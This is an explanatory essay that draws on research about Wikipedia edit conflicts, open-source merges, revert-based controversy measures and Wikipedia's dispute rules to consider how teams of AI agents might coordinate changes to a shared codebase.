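# What volunteer collaborations such as Wikipedia teach about coordinating many AI agents on one shared work

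## What do an encyclopedia written by volunteers and a codebase written by AI agents have in common?

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia that volunteers write and almost anyone can edit. It began on 15 January 2001. By January 2023 its English edition had 6.6 million articles and more than 44 million registered editors, about 1.1 million of whom had edited more than ten times. These counts come from *How Did They Build the Free Encyclopedia?*, a review by Ren, Zhang and Kraut of 217 studies of how Wikipedia's editors work together. Open-source software is written in a similar way. Its programmers may never meet, but they change the same source code, which anyone may read, copy and modify. The operating system Linux is the best-known example.

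AI agents now do work of this kind too. An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a search engine or a file editor, and takes many actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) describes a small example, an agent called CLAIRE that looks for contradictions in Wikipedia. Given one fact, CLAIRE searches the encyclopedia for passages that might contradict it, checks them, and uses what it finds to choose the next search. It then hands the suspicious cases to a human. CLAIRE works alone and does not edit anything, but coding agents do, and developers have begun to run them in teams, with as many as 1,000 agents on a single formal proof (a proof that a computer can check).

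In both cases, many contributors change a shared artifact, meaning a single work such as an article, a codebase (the full source code of a program) or a proof. Most of the difficulties in both settings arise because one contributor may change something that another already relies on.

### Peer production

The legal scholar Yochai Benkler called the volunteers' way of working "peer production", meaning production by many self-selected contributors, without wages or managers assigning most tasks. People in a market respond to prices, and people in a firm follow managers' instructions. Benkler (2002), in *Coase's Penguin, or, Linux and The Nature of the Firm*, pointed out that programmers mostly do neither when choosing what to work on in free software.

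Benkler argues that peer production works because people usually know better than a firm what they are good at. A firm has to specify a person's abilities to assign or price their work, but talent, attention and motivation vary too much for an outsider to specify them well. Peer production lets people pick their own tasks. This also lets in people who misjudge themselves, so, Benkler observed, practically every successful project has some form of peer review or statistical weeding-out.

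Benkler also set three conditions for peer production. The work must divide into modules that people can produce independently. Most modules should be small, so that someone with little motivation or time can still finish one. Novels meet both of these conditions poorly. Finally, combining the modules must take little effort, including the effort of defending the project against incompetent or malicious contributions. Benkler did not claim that peer production would replace firms or that it is always more efficient.

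A team of agents is usually not peer production in this sense, since a person or another program starts the agents and often assigns the tasks. The original argument for small modules, that they attract volunteers with only five minutes to spare, also doesn't apply to agents. But modularity and easy integration are properties of the work, so they matter whoever does it. In a codebase, version control handles the integration.

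### Versions, branches and merges

Wikipedia and software projects both keep a version history, which stores a new version alongside the old ones each time a contributor saves a change. According to *Stigmergic Coordination in Wikipedia* (Rezgui and Crowston, 2018), each entry in Wikipedia's history includes the time, the size of the change, an optional comment, and the editor's name or, for an anonymous edit, a network address. Anyone can view a diff, a line-by-line comparison of two versions. A revert is an edit that undoes an earlier edit, usually by restoring a previous version. The undone version stays in the history, so someone else can undo the revert.

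Software projects add branches:

1. A contributor makes a separate line of versions, a branch, starting from the current one. Changes on the branch affect nobody else.
2. Other contributors meanwhile work on branches of their own.
3. To combine two branches, the software finds the last version they had in common and compares each branch with it, line by line. This is a merge.
4. Where only one branch changed a line, the software takes that change. Where both changed the same line in different ways, it reports a merge conflict: two changes to the same lines that it cannot combine by itself. A person or an agent then has to decide.

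Ordinary editing on Wikipedia doesn't use such branches, and a saved edit normally becomes the public version at once. But an editor who opens a page works on a private copy for a few minutes, and if someone else saves in the meantime, the software attempts a similar merge. It merges silently when it can, according to a discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator, the issue tracker for Wikipedia's software, and shows the editor a conflict screen only when the merge fails.

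### A clean merge that breaks the work

Suppose a shop's program adds up an order with a function called `total()`. (A function is a piece of code that other code runs by calling its name.) Contributor A finds the name too vague, renames the function `order_total()` and updates every existing call. Contributor B, on another branch, writes a monthly report that calls `total()`.

| File | Last common version | A's branch | B's branch | After the merge |
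|---|---|---|---|---|
| orders | defines `total()` | defines `order_total()` | defines `total()` | defines `order_total()` |
| invoice | calls `total()` | calls `order_total()` | calls `total()` | calls `order_total()` |
| report | absent | absent | calls `total()` | calls `total()` |

No line changed on both branches, so the merge goes through without a warning. The program worked on each branch, but now it breaks because the report calls a function that no longer exists. This is a semantic conflict, in which two changes merge without a warning but contradict each other in meaning or behaviour. Conflicts like this are common. In a thesis covering 451 open-source Java projects, da Silva found that most conflicts that stopped merged code from building came from declarations that someone had removed or renamed.

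A rename is also fairly easy to catch, because in many programming languages the program won't build and the error message identifies the missing name. *Detecting Semantic Conflicts using Static Analysis* (De Jesus, Bonifácio and Borba, 2023) describes a conflict that is harder to catch. A program cleans up text by deleting "weasel words" such as "possibly". One developer adds a step to the same block of code that deletes repeated words. Another, unaware of this, changes the condition at the top of the block so that it runs only if the text contains weasel words. Both developers did what their tasks required, the merge succeeds, and the program builds. But given "the the dog", which has no weasel words, the program now leaves the repetition in place.

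It is hard to establish how common such cases are. Shen, Gulzar and colleagues (2022), in *A Characterization Study of Merge Conflicts in Java Projects*, replayed 117,218 merges from 208 projects. About one in seven (15,886) produced an ordinary textual conflict. Only 79 merged cleanly and then failed to build, and only 33 built and then failed a test. Those last two counts are minimums, because the researchers could look for build failures only where both branches had built on their own, and for test failures only where both had passed their tests. A test also catches only what its author thought of. Semantic conflicts take more work to repair, too. Of the 320 genuine textual conflicts the team inspected, developers resolved 206 by keeping one side's version whole, whereas most build and test conflicts needed both sides' edits plus further ones.

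The same thing happens in prose. Suppose the history section of an article about a bridge gives the opening year as 1931. Editor A finds a better source and corrects the year to 1932. Editor B, who has read the old version, adds a sentence to the introduction saying that the bridge was the longest in the country when it opened in 1931. Because the edits are in different paragraphs, the software combines them, and the introduction now contradicts the history section. *WikiContradiction* (2021) calls the result a self-contradiction article. *Help:Edit conflict*, a wiki help page from Joomla, an open-source project for building websites, uses the term "logical edit conflicts" for the cause, which the software's conflict check cannot detect.

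An encyclopedia has no equivalent of a failed build, so such contradictions can remain until a reader notices them. Semnani and colleagues drew 700 facts at random from English Wikipedia. CLAIRE flagged 44 as possibly inconsistent with other content there, and human checkers confirmed 23. The researchers estimate from this that at least 3.3% of facts contradict another (99% confidence interval 1.6% to 5.0%). The invented bridge resembles the real cases. In the larger dataset they later built, 54.7% of the contradictions were numerical, and 42% of those were off by one, often in a date. The causes they name include outdated information and simple error as well as editors' limited awareness of related content, so the 3.3% does not measure clashing edits alone.

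### Dependencies and traces

*The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* (Malone and Crowston, 1994) defines coordination as "managing dependencies between activities". Activities that do not depend on each other need no coordination. If B's report had called a different function, A could have renamed `total()` without coordinating with B.

Malone and Crowston listed common dependencies and several ways of managing each. Activities may compete for a limited resource, which people can allocate first come, first served, by a manager's decision or by bidding. One activity may produce what another consumes, so the first must finish and deliver something usable before the second can start. Some activities must not happen at the same time. For example, if two computer processes read the same account balance, and each adds a deposit and writes back the sum, one deposit is lost. The rename is a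 producer-consumer dependency, because B's report uses a function whose name A controls. A project could handle it by fixing names in advance, by notifying everyone of a rename, or by finishing the rename before anyone starts on the report. The dependency is the same whichever method the project uses, so it is reasonable to look for solutions in one field and try them in another.

Most of these methods require people to talk or to agree on a rule beforehand. Large open projects get a lot done without either, through stigmergy. The French entomologist Pierre-Paul Grassé proposed the concept in 1959 to explain how insects build together. A termite drops its mud on an existing pile, and the bigger pile attracts more mud. *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism I* (Heylighen, 2016) describes the principle this way: work leaves a trace in the environment, and the trace stimulates further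 work by the same or other agents ("agents" here includes insects and people).

Programmers do something similar with code. Bolici, Howison and Crowston (2015) studied two open-source chat programs in *Stigmergic coordination in FLOSS development teams*. They quote a developer who noticed the wrong month in a project file and decided to fix it. Another liked a colleague's proposal until he looked at the code and began to doubt part of it. These examples do not establish how much coordination happens this way.

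Rezgui and Crowston tried to measure how often Wikipedia editors coordinate through the text alone. They linked each edit to whoever had last edited the same line, then removed every link where the later editor had ever replied to the earlier one on the article's talk page, where editors discuss changes. For the article on Abraham Lincoln, 16,065 of 19,534 links remained, about four fifths. That share overstates cooperation, because the links include editors returning to their own lines, and about a third of those remaining were vandalism or its repair. Some editors may also have read the talk page without writing on it. In a further sample of 61 articles, the better ones had more edits of every kind, and the weaker ones showed very little coordination through discussion. Editors seem to need only the text to fix a typo, remove an insult or do some substantive writing, but the editors of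 good articles also tend to discuss their changes.

Stigmergy also fails if contributors cannot see the traces others leave. B could not react to A's rename, which stayed on A's branch until the merge. Branches shield contributors from each other's half-finished work, but they also hide changes that others need to know about.

### Consistency, accountability and safety

Ways of organising such work can be judged on consistency, accountability and safety. Consistency means that the parts of the work agree with each other, so that function calls match the functions they call and an article's introduction matches its body. Accountability means that others can trace each change to someone responsible for it who can explain and fix it. Safety means that no contributor, alone or with others, does serious harm, such as destroying data or planting a hidden weakness in widely used software.

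A project can meet one standard and miss another. An article can be consistent but false, and malicious code can build and pass every test. In the weasel-word example, a complete version history would show which developer made each change, and both could defend their changes, but the fault lay in the combination, which neither had written.

Malone and Crowston asked whether lessons from human coordination could help with computational systems. The question has become more practical because Wikipedia's software has kept nearly every version of every article, so researchers can count what volunteers did over two decades. The record for teams of agents is far shorter. Agents working on one codebase also face many of the same dependencies and often use the same version-control tools.

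The comparison may still fail because, as Malone and Crowston wrote in the same survey, incentives, motivations and emotions usually matter far more among people than in computer systems, where a programmer completely controls the incentives of a program module. AI agents fit neither description well, since developers train them rather than write out their behaviour line by line. Benkler's argument that large projects can average out the contributors who get things wrong depends on volunteers differing from one another, so it applies much less to copies of one model that make the same mistake. Volunteers also get tired, which ends some disputes that two agents would have no reason to drop. Many care about their reputation, though probably not all, since Benkler observed that the Apache web-server project did not publish individual contributors' names. Volunteers can also leave, so a project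 has to keep them willing to contribute as well as keep its text correct. Checks on the text are therefore more likely to carry over to agents than sanctions that work because people mind them.

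## How often do volunteers fight over edits, and how is it measured?

Researchers who study disputes on Wikipedia mostly count reverts. A revert undoes another editor's change, which is often a sign of disagreement, and the version history records it. Wikipedia has millions of articles, so researchers need a program that can count reverts without understanding the text.

### Finding reverts

The usual method gives every version of an article a hash, a short string that a fixed formula computes from the text. Identical texts always have the same hash, and different texts almost never do. Suppose three editors save these versions, one after another (the hashes are invented and shortened):

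| Version | Text | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The bridge opened in 1932. | a41c |
| 2 | The bridge opened in 1931. | 7e90 |
| 3 | The bridge opened in 1932. | a41c |

Version 3 has the same hash as version 1, so the program records that the third editor reverted the second. Researchers call this an identity revert. Meta-Wiki's *Research:Revert*, a page where Wikipedia researchers describe their methods, also covers partial reverts, which undo only part of an earlier change. If the second editor had also written that the bridge was green, and the third had corrected the year but kept the colour, the result would match no earlier version and the program would miss the partial revert. The program also misses a revert when an editor restores an old version in full but changes something else before saving.

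A third group, declared reverts, are edits labeled as reverts. Editors often write "revert" in the edit comment, and the software tags edits made with its "undo" and "rollback" functions. Since 2020, it has also tagged many manual reverts.

Hashes find most of the reverts that editors declare. A 2007 study by Kittur and colleagues put the figure at 94%, though Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues (2007), in *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia*, note that editors probably left other reverts without a clear label. The share missed also varies by article, so a method that works well on average can do badly on a page where people are fighting. Sumi, Yasseri and colleagues (2011), in *Edit wars in Wikipedia*, counted reverts in 40 articles by both hash and comment. Hashes missed 328 of 4,431 declared reverts (about 7%) for "Global warming", but 472 of 988 (nearly half) for "Gaza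 war". Perhaps editors of an article about current events more often add something new while they restore the old text.

### Why most reverts are not fights

Much reverting is routine upkeep. Priedhorsky and colleagues had three judges review 676 reverted versions with the reverting editor's comment hidden. At least two judges found damage, such as nonsense, obscenities or deleted text, in 60% of them. The rest included content disputes and edits that editors had undone themselves after changing their minds. Research by Kiesel and colleagues, summarised on Meta-Wiki, attributes 9% of identity reverts to editors reverting themselves and 11% to edit wars, in which editors who disagree revert each other repeatedly.

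A raw count of reverts is a poor guide to conflict because it includes reverts of vandalism, which articles on famous people attract. Using hashes to detect reverts, Sumi and colleagues found 1,754 in the peaceful article on Benjamin Franklin, but only 1,039 in the article on the Liancourt Rocks, islets claimed by both Korea and Japan, where editors had fought a major edit war.

### A measure of controversy

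The same group of researchers, which included Taha Yasseri and János Kertész, developed a measure that filters out most of this upkeep. They call it M:

M = E × Σ min(N₁, N₂)

The sum runs over pairs of editors who have each reverted the other at least once. N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of edits the two have made to the article, and each pair adds the smaller number. E is the number of editors who have taken part in a mutual revert. The sum leaves out the pair with the highest value so that a personal quarrel between two people does not make an article controversial.

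Suppose six editors of an article have reverted each other in three pairs:

| Pair | Edits to the article | Smaller count | In the sum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna and Ben | 900 and 600 | 600 | no, highest pair |
| Carla and Dev | 500 and 400 | 400 | yes |
| Eli and Fay | 3 and 2 | 2 | yes |

Here E is 6, so M = 6 × (400 + 2) = 2,412. Carla and Dev, veterans of the article, account for 2,400 of that, and the newcomers, Anna and Ben, account for 12. If Carla and Dev had never reverted each other, E would be 4 and M would be only 4 × 2 = 8, however long Anna and Ben kept reverting each other.

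Using the smaller of the two editors' edit counts keeps vandalism from adding much to the sum. A vandal rarely makes many edits before experienced editors get the account banned, so a clash between a veteran with 900 edits and a vandal with two adds only 2. Two people who have each made hundreds of edits to an article and undo each other's work probably disagree about what it should say.

Later papers do not all define M the same way. *Modeling Social Dynamics in a Collaborative Environment* (Iñiguez, Török and colleagues, 2014) describes E as the number of all editors involved in the article, which would give much larger values for any popular page. Scores from two papers are comparable only if both define E the same way.

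To test M, Sumi and colleagues judged random samples of 30 English articles at several levels of the score. They considered 27% of the articles controversial at an M of 50, 60% at 1,000 and 97% at 5,600. They also checked the 30 top-ranked articles in each of five language editions. When articles were ranked by M, 95% of these were controversial, compared with 85% when ranked by a plain count of reverts and 92% by a count of mutual reverts. Most of the improvement comes from counting only mutual reverts, and weighting by experience adds a little more.

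### How much of Wikipedia is in dispute

Yasseri, Sumi and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamics of conflicts in Wikipedia*, applied M to a January 2010 copy of the English edition that contained the full history of 3.2 million articles. They removed articles with fewer than 1,000 characters or fewer than 100 edits, which left about 223,000. Around 12,000 of these had an M above 1,000, the researchers' threshold for calling an article controversial, and fewer than 100 had an M above a million.

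That is about 0.4% of all articles. A year earlier, Sumi and colleagues had reached a similar result with a more generous criterion, estimating that 24,000 of 3 million articles, or less than 1%, were controversial. They concluded that earlier work had significantly overstated how contentious editing is, because researchers had sampled heavily edited or heavily viewed pages and some of their methods counted vandalism as dispute. For example, one earlier study, which counted the words that editors deleted from each other's text, reported a significant dispute in the article "Podcast". One of the two editors involved had edited the article exactly once, pasting its text in repeatedly until it was 20 times as long, and the other had removed the copies.

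The correction is convincing for Wikipedia as a whole, but the percentage is low because it counts all articles. Most have one author or a few who hardly interact, as Iñiguez and colleagues note, leaving little chance of a fight. Among the 223,000 longer and busier articles, the 12,000 controversial ones make up about 5%. A codebase that hundreds of agents change at once is more like those busy articles than a typical one, so the 1% figure is a poor guide to how often agents will clash.

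Disputes also take up time outside the articles. In *He says, she says* (2007), Kittur, Suh and colleagues examined the growth of "non-direct work", meaning effort that goes into coordination and conflict rather than directly into articles. Chi (2007), one of the researchers, said in a talk that coordination was taking more effort across Wikipedia as a whole. According to Priedhorsky and colleagues, the researchers also found that editors were using reverts more and more. These findings come from Wikipedia's early years of rapid growth, so they don't establish how large the share of non-direct work is today. Meta-Wiki gives a revert rate of 6.7% across all Wikimedia projects in January 2020. Some coordination may also help, since Rezgui and Crowston found more discussion behind the better articles.

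### How disputes develop

Yasseri and colleagues also followed M over the life of each controversial article and found three patterns:

- **Consensus.** M rises slowly, then fast, and then levels off as the editors settle. The article on the Muhammad cartoons that the Danish newspaper *Jyllands-Posten* published is an example.
- **Temporary consensus.** Fights and quiet periods alternate, as in the article "Iran". In 44 articles on topics that the news hardly affects, about 1,300 edits on average separated one fight from the next.
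- **Never-ending war.** M keeps climbing and the editors never settle. The examples are "Anarchism" and "Barack Obama".

Most of the controversial articles fitted either the first pattern or the last. Consensus was rarer among articles with a higher final M, and no article with a final M above a million reached it.

M makes some disputes look longer than they were. Gandica, Sampaio dos Aidos and Carvalho (2018), in *The dynamic nature of conflict in Wikipedia*, point out that once two editors have reverted each other, every later edit they make can raise M, even if they now cooperate. Bots raise it as well. They therefore propose a measure that counts the reverts between such pairs instead of their edits. The two measures have 80 of their 100 most controversial articles in common. But in the history of "Anarchism", the new measure stays flat during several periods in which M rises, which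 suggests that at least one of the "never-ending" wars had pauses.

A few editors often do most of the fighting. Yasseri and colleagues found that in many articles, five pairs of editors accounted for more than half of M. The exceptions were controversial articles with more than 10,000 edits, where new opponents kept replacing the old ones. The researchers also read talk pages and got the impression that the most active participants hardly ever changed their opinion, and that debates usually ended because someone from outside intervened, people were exhausted or one side clearly outnumbered the other. They based this on a qualitative reading rather than a count. If they are right, many disputes among volunteers end for reasons that have little to do with who was correct.

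### Long phases of calm and conflict

DeDeo (2016), in *Conflict and Computation on Wikipedia*, studied the order of reverts instead of their number. He took 62 of the most-edited pages and reduced each page's edit history to a string of Rs and Cs, with R for a revert and C for any other edit. He then fitted a hidden Markov model to each string. In this model, the page is always in one of several hidden states, each with its own probability that the next edit will be a revert and its own probabilities of moving to each of the other states. An algorithm searches for the probabilities that best fit the string, and a further calculation finds the most likely state at each edit.

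On most pages the best model had six or more states, which fell into two groups, and pages rarely moved between them. The page on George W. Bush switched groups only 16 times in 45,448 edits. Across the sample, a page stayed in one group for 190 days on average. Reverts were about 2.5 times as common in one group as in the other, so DeDeo called the groups high-conflict and low-conflict phases. Because the method always divides the states into two groups, the length of the phases is more informative than their number. The model's estimate of how long a page takes to leave a phase was on average 50 times what DeDeo got after shuffling the links between states.

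The phase names are slightly misleading, because runs of several reverts in a row, which usually mean an edit war between a few people, are more typical of the low-conflict phase. In the high-conflict phase, edits and reverts typically alternate. Much of this is vandalism and its repair, and some is editors rejecting one proposal after another.

DeDeo then looked for what makes a page switch, and found little:

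| Possible cause | Cases near a switch | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Administrators restrict or reopen editing | 8.8% of 1,545 such actions | 2.3% |
| An editor with an unusually high rate of blocks dominates | 212 of 710 switches to high conflict | 208 |
| A spike in news coverage | 146 of 1,367 switches | 126 |

Most page restrictions were not followed by a switch, but when one did follow, it was usually in the intended direction. Troublesome individuals made no detectable difference. The evidence comes from 62 exceptional pages, and an association in time does not prove a cause. Still, the results count against the idea that removing the worst participant is enough to end a long conflict.

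### Simulated editors

Some researchers have built simulations to find out how little it takes to produce such patterns. In the model of Iñiguez and colleagues, each editor has an opinion between 0 and 1, and the article has a position on the same scale. If an editor's opinion differs from the article's position by more than a fixed tolerance, the editor moves the article part of the way towards that opinion. Otherwise, the editor leaves the article alone, and the editor's opinion moves towards the article's position. Editors with similar opinions also talk to each other, which brings their opinions closer together.

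Suppose the tolerance is 0.5 and each edit closes a fifth of the gap. The article is at 0.56, one editor is at 0, and another is at 1.

1. The editor at 0 is 0.56 away, which is too far, and moves the article to 0.44.
2. The editor at 1 is now 0.56 away and moves it back to 0.56.
3. As long as they take turns, this never stops.
4. If the editor at 0 happens to come twice in a row, the article is only 0.44 away on the second visit. The editor accepts it and drifts towards it, to about 0.09. From there even 0.56 is close enough, and the dispute is over.

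With a tolerance of 0.6, neither would have edited at all. The researchers proved that a fixed group of editors always settles eventually, because a lucky run like the one in step 4 must occur, though it may take an astronomically long time. If new editors with random opinions keep replacing old ones, the group is certain to settle only if tolerance is above a threshold, about 0.56 in this example. Below that threshold, the outcome depends on how quickly editors are replaced. At a tolerance of 0.42, tripling the replacement rate turned a mostly peaceful simulated article into one with almost constant conflict.

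Gandica and colleagues left the conversations out of their model and let simulated editors restore old versions. Tolerance alone sets the level of conflict in this model, with values of 0.18, 0.10 and 0.05 giving low, medium and high conflict.

Both models produce curves that look like those of real articles, but nobody has measured the tolerance of real editors, and Gandica and colleagues chose several other settings to fit the data. The models show that intolerance and turnover can cause long edit wars, but not that they do so on Wikipedia. DeDeo found no unusual turnover when pages switched phase. About 20% of the editors active in the 100 edits before a switch were also active in the 100 after it, slightly more than at an arbitrary point. He suggests that a steady arrival of newcomers may still keep pages on the border between calm and conflict. This idea is worth testing on agents, because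 an agent that starts without any record of earlier decisions is like a newcomer. A team that keeps starting new agents this way might reopen settled questions even if no agent is stubborn.

### What reverts leave out

Some disputes leave few reverts that a hash can detect, because an editor may rewrite an opponent's paragraph bit by bit or undo only the sentence that matters. Wikipedia's page on reverting counts partial reverts towards the three-revert limit, so its definition of a revert is broader than the one most researchers use. People also argue on talk pages and over policies. According to Yasseri and colleagues, editors of the Hungarian edition mostly fight in the article itself, whereas English-speaking editors also argue at length on talk pages.

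Reverts can also stop because an editor has given up and left, which looks the same in the edit history as if the two sides had agreed. DeDeo cites research in which the feeling of rejection after a revert was a significant factor in discouraging women from contributing.

An absence of reverts also does not mean that the text is consistent. In the earlier example of the bridge with two opening years, neither editor undid the other's work, so M would be zero even though the article contradicts itself. A team of agents could go weeks without a revert and still produce code that does not work, so finding out whether their work fits together requires testing the work itself.

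## Which rules stop volunteers from undoing each other's work?

Wikipedia's editors have a series of procedures for disputes, ranging from a notice that politely asks others to wait, up to a committee that can ban people. Most of them limit what editors may do to an article while they argue, or bring in someone else to decide, without settling who is right about the article.

Suppose an article about a bridge does not yet give an opening date. The bridge opened to pedestrians in November 1931 and to cars in May 1932. Greta thinks a road bridge opens when cars can cross it, and Hugo thinks it opens when the public can first use it.

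### Asking others to wait

On Monday morning, Greta starts a long rewrite of the history section. She puts an "in use" notice at the top of the article to ask other editors not to change it for a while. Hugo sees the notice and waits. At 10:00 Greta saves the finished text, which includes the sentence "The bridge opened in 1932", and removes the notice.

The notice depends on courtesy, since the software would have let Hugo save at any time. It helps prevent accidents, such as two people rewriting the same paragraph at once, but doesn't help when editors disagree. Editors also forget to remove it, so by custom others may take it down after a few hours without an edit. Evidence on how often people respect it is hard to find.

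### Bold, revert, discuss

Wikipedia encourages editors to make changes without asking first, partly because this is a quick way to find out whether anyone objects. Under Wikipedia's edit warring policy, someone who objects may revert the change, and this alone does not count as an edit war. The two editors should then discuss the change. Editors call this cycle "bold, revert, discuss".

At 11:00 Hugo deletes Greta's sentence. If she follows the cycle, she explains her reasons on the talk page, and the article contains no date until they agree.

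This keeps the article stable but favours the older text, because Hugo can remove the sentence with one click, while Greta has to persuade someone who may not want to be persuaded. The evidence for the cycle is indirect. Rezgui and Crowston found only a correlation between discussion and better articles, and important topics may attract both good editors and long discussions.

### The three-revert rule

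Greta doesn't wait for a discussion. She restores her sentence, and an edit war begins.

| Time | Edit | Greta's reverts in the past 24 hours | Hugo's reverts in the past 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 10:00 | Greta adds "The bridge opened in 1932" | 0 | 0 |
| Mon 11:00 | Hugo deletes the sentence | 0 | 1 |
| Mon 12:00 | Greta restores it | 1 | 1 |
| Mon 14:00 | Hugo deletes it | 1 | 2 |
| Mon 15:00 | Greta restores it | 2 | 2 |
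| Mon 18:00 | Hugo changes 1932 to 1931 | 2 | 3 |
| Mon 19:00 | Greta changes it back | 3 | 3 |
| Tue 10:30 | Hugo changes it to 1931 again | 3 | 4 |

Under the three-revert rule, an editor "must not perform more than three reverts on a single page" within 24 hours. Hugo made his first revert at 11:00 on Monday, so his fourth, at 10:30 on Tuesday, breaks the rule. His last two edits changed only the year, but partial reverts count too. Several reverts by the same person, with no one else's edits in between, count as one.

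The three-revert rule dates from November 2004, according to *Are anonymity-seekers just like everybody else?* (2019), a study of people who edit Wikipedia through Tor, a network that hides its users' addresses. Editors soon disagreed about how literally to read the rule. *Three-revert rule* (2005), an article in Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost, describes a case in which an administrator blocked both sides of an edit war, including a long-time editor. The debate that followed was partly about whether the rule applied to any reverts, as it now does, or only to repeated reverts of the same content.

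Some reverts are exempt:

- undoing one's own edits, or edits to one's own user pages
- undoing obvious vandalism, unambiguous spam, or edits that banned users make in defiance of a ban
- removing clear copyright violations or clearly illegal material
- removing libellous, biased or poorly sourced claims about living people

None of these helps Hugo. He can't call Greta's sentence vandalism, because she wrote it in good faith, and being right is not a defence under the policy. The software does not detect violations, so another editor has to report him. An administrator then blocks him from editing for 24 hours, the usual penalty for a first offence. If he had broken the rule by mistake, he could have undone his last revert and hoped for leniency. Greta stopped at three reverts and gets a warning, though the administrator could block her too, because edit warring does not require a fourth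 revert.

The number of reverts has little to do with the merits of the dispute. Hugo reverted first, so he used up his three reverts first, and Greta's version stood on Monday night. If a third editor, Iris, had sided with Hugo, the two could have made six reverts to Greta's three. The policy partly allows for this by treating the same revert from another, independent editor as a sign of consensus. This is reasonable when the second editor is independent, but Iris might be a friend whom Hugo asked for help.

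Editors can also treat a cap as an allowance. Someone who reverts three times a day makes 21 reverts a week without exceeding the limit. Under the policy, the rule does not entitle anyone to a fixed number of reverts, and a fourth revert just after the 24 hours will usually count as edit warring. But administrators must then judge whether it does, and a numerical limit was supposed to make such judgement less necessary. On contentious topics, administrators can lower the limit to one revert or ban reverting altogether.

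There is little direct evidence that the rule works. In the Tor study, edit wars rarely lasted more than several days, and most violations ended soon because administrators banned the addresses. But Wikipedia routinely bans Tor addresses, so this is weak evidence about the rule. DeDeo found that runs of reverts are typical of calmer phases, and he suggests that this tit-for-tat may help editors manage conflict. These runs probably often break the rule, which raises a doubt about it, but he found only an association, and his data do not count reverts per person. A better test would follow similar disputes under different limits. Comparing articles before and after administrators impose a one-revert limit would not be enough, since they probably impose it when a dispute is at its worst and likely to calm down anyway.

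### Page protection

On Wednesday a newspaper runs a story about the bridge, and people without accounts start changing the year. Greta asks for page protection, which restricts who can edit an article. An administrator semi-protects it for a week, so only people with accounts at least four days old and at least ten edits can change it. A stricter level requires 30 days and 500 edits, and full protection allows only administrators to edit.

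Semi-protection stops the newcomers, but Greta and Hugo have old accounts and can keep editing. Full protection would stop them both, but it would also freeze the article with whichever year it showed at the time, and one of them would think that year was wrong.

Page protection clearly stops people without accounts from editing. In *Page Protection*, Hill and Shaw (2015) assembled records of 355,532 periods of protection on English Wikipedia between 2008 and 2015. People without accounts edited during only 6% of the protected periods, compared with 65% of the unprotected periods on the same pages. Hill and Shaw attribute even the edits during protection to irregularities in the records. Among protected periods that began and ended within the data, the median length was 14 days.

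Page protection affects many readers even though few pages are protected. In one week of December 2013, protected articles were less than 0.4% of the articles people viewed but received about 14% of the views. Many of those readers, who are potential editors, saw no edit button.

It is much less clear whether protection ends disputes. Articles often become quieter afterwards, but *Protection from Evil and Good* (Ruprechter, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) found that editing peaks just before someone requests protection and falls just after, whatever the administrator decides. People request protection when a dispute is at its worst, and many disputes then die down without it. This fits DeDeo's finding that restrictions seldom coincided with a change of phase.

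Ruprechter and colleagues used the refused requests as a comparison group, pairing 24,154 articles that administrators had protected with 24,154 whose protection they had refused. The articles in each pair matched on topic and were similar in quality, length, and recent edits and reverts. The researchers then compared how quality changed over the next 13 weeks, using a program that scores articles mainly on structure, such as the number of sections and references.

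The differences were small. After 12 weeks, articles protected for a week or more had gained about 2% of a standard deviation in quality relative to the others (a measure of how widely scores vary between articles). Articles in the lowest quarter for quality lost about 4% just after a seven-day protection, though most of these recovered. Those in the highest quarter gained about 6% by week 12, but that gain was not statistically significant. This is probably because strangers' edits tend to help poor articles more than good ones, which they can more easily make worse.

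This is the best evidence on protection, but administrators may have refused some requests because they could see that the trouble was already over, and the matching would not fully capture that. The quality score also does not measure whether an article is true or whether its editors have stopped fighting. It is also doubtful that protection moves a fight to the talk page. Ruprechter and colleagues cite research by Klapper and Reitzig, who found that affected editors became less active on the talk pages of protected articles and more active elsewhere.

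### Requests for comment

Greta and Hugo finally argue on the talk page, and neither gives way. Greta opens a request for comment, which invites other editors to discuss the question. She asks, "Which opening year should the article give?" If she had asked whether Hugo should stop inserting a false date, the editors would probably have discussed Hugo instead of the year.

Eight people comment over the following weeks. An experienced editor who has not taken part then reads the discussion, judges what the participants agree on and closes it with a written summary. In it, the editor recommends giving both dates, and the sentence becomes "The bridge opened to pedestrians in 1931 and to cars in 1932."

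Many requests for comment are never formally closed. Jane Im, Amy Zhang and two colleagues studied requests from 2011 to 2017, and the dataset published with the study (Im, 2018) contains 7,316 of them. MIT News' *Why some Wikipedia disputes go unresolved* reports that someone formally closed about 57%. Roughly a tenth ended informally because the participants overwhelmingly agreed. The remaining third were still unresolved when a bot removed the invitation to comment after 30 days.

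The researchers also interviewed ten of the editors who close requests most often. From the interviews and the data, they identified several reasons for failure:

- The person who opened the request stated the question unclearly or in a deliberately biased way.
- The participants bickered, and the discussion became too long and tangled for anyone to want to read it all.
- The topic was too obscure to interest outsiders.

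Closing a long argument is unpaid work, and Zhang said too few people were willing to do it. The team trained a model to predict, a week into a discussion, whether the discussion would be resolved, and the model was right 75% of the time. Always guessing "resolved" would be right about 67% of the time on the full dataset, so the improvement is modest if the test cases resembled that dataset.

The study shows how often requests reach a decision, but not how often the losing side accepts it or whether the same disputes would have ended without a request. Still, a failure rate of one third is high for a procedure meant mainly to produce a decision.

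### Arbitration

Hugo does not accept the result. Every few days he deletes the mention of 1932. Others restore it, and administrators block him for longer each time, but he always comes back. After several months, Greta takes the case to the Arbitration Committee, 15 editors elected by the community whose decisions are final. The committee may judge how editors behave but not what an article should say, so it cannot rule on when the bridge opened. It bans Hugo from editing anything about bridges.

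*Canceling Disputes* (Grisel, 2023) examines whether Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee treats well-connected editors more leniently. Grisel studied all 524 cases that the committee decided between February 2004 and July 2020, and interviewed 28 people, including arbitrators and editors they had sanctioned. Grisel estimated how well connected each person was by counting their edits to pages about Wikipedia's own rules and governance. Editors who received harsh penalties, such as a ban from Wikipedia, had typically made fewer of these edits than editors who were only admonished.

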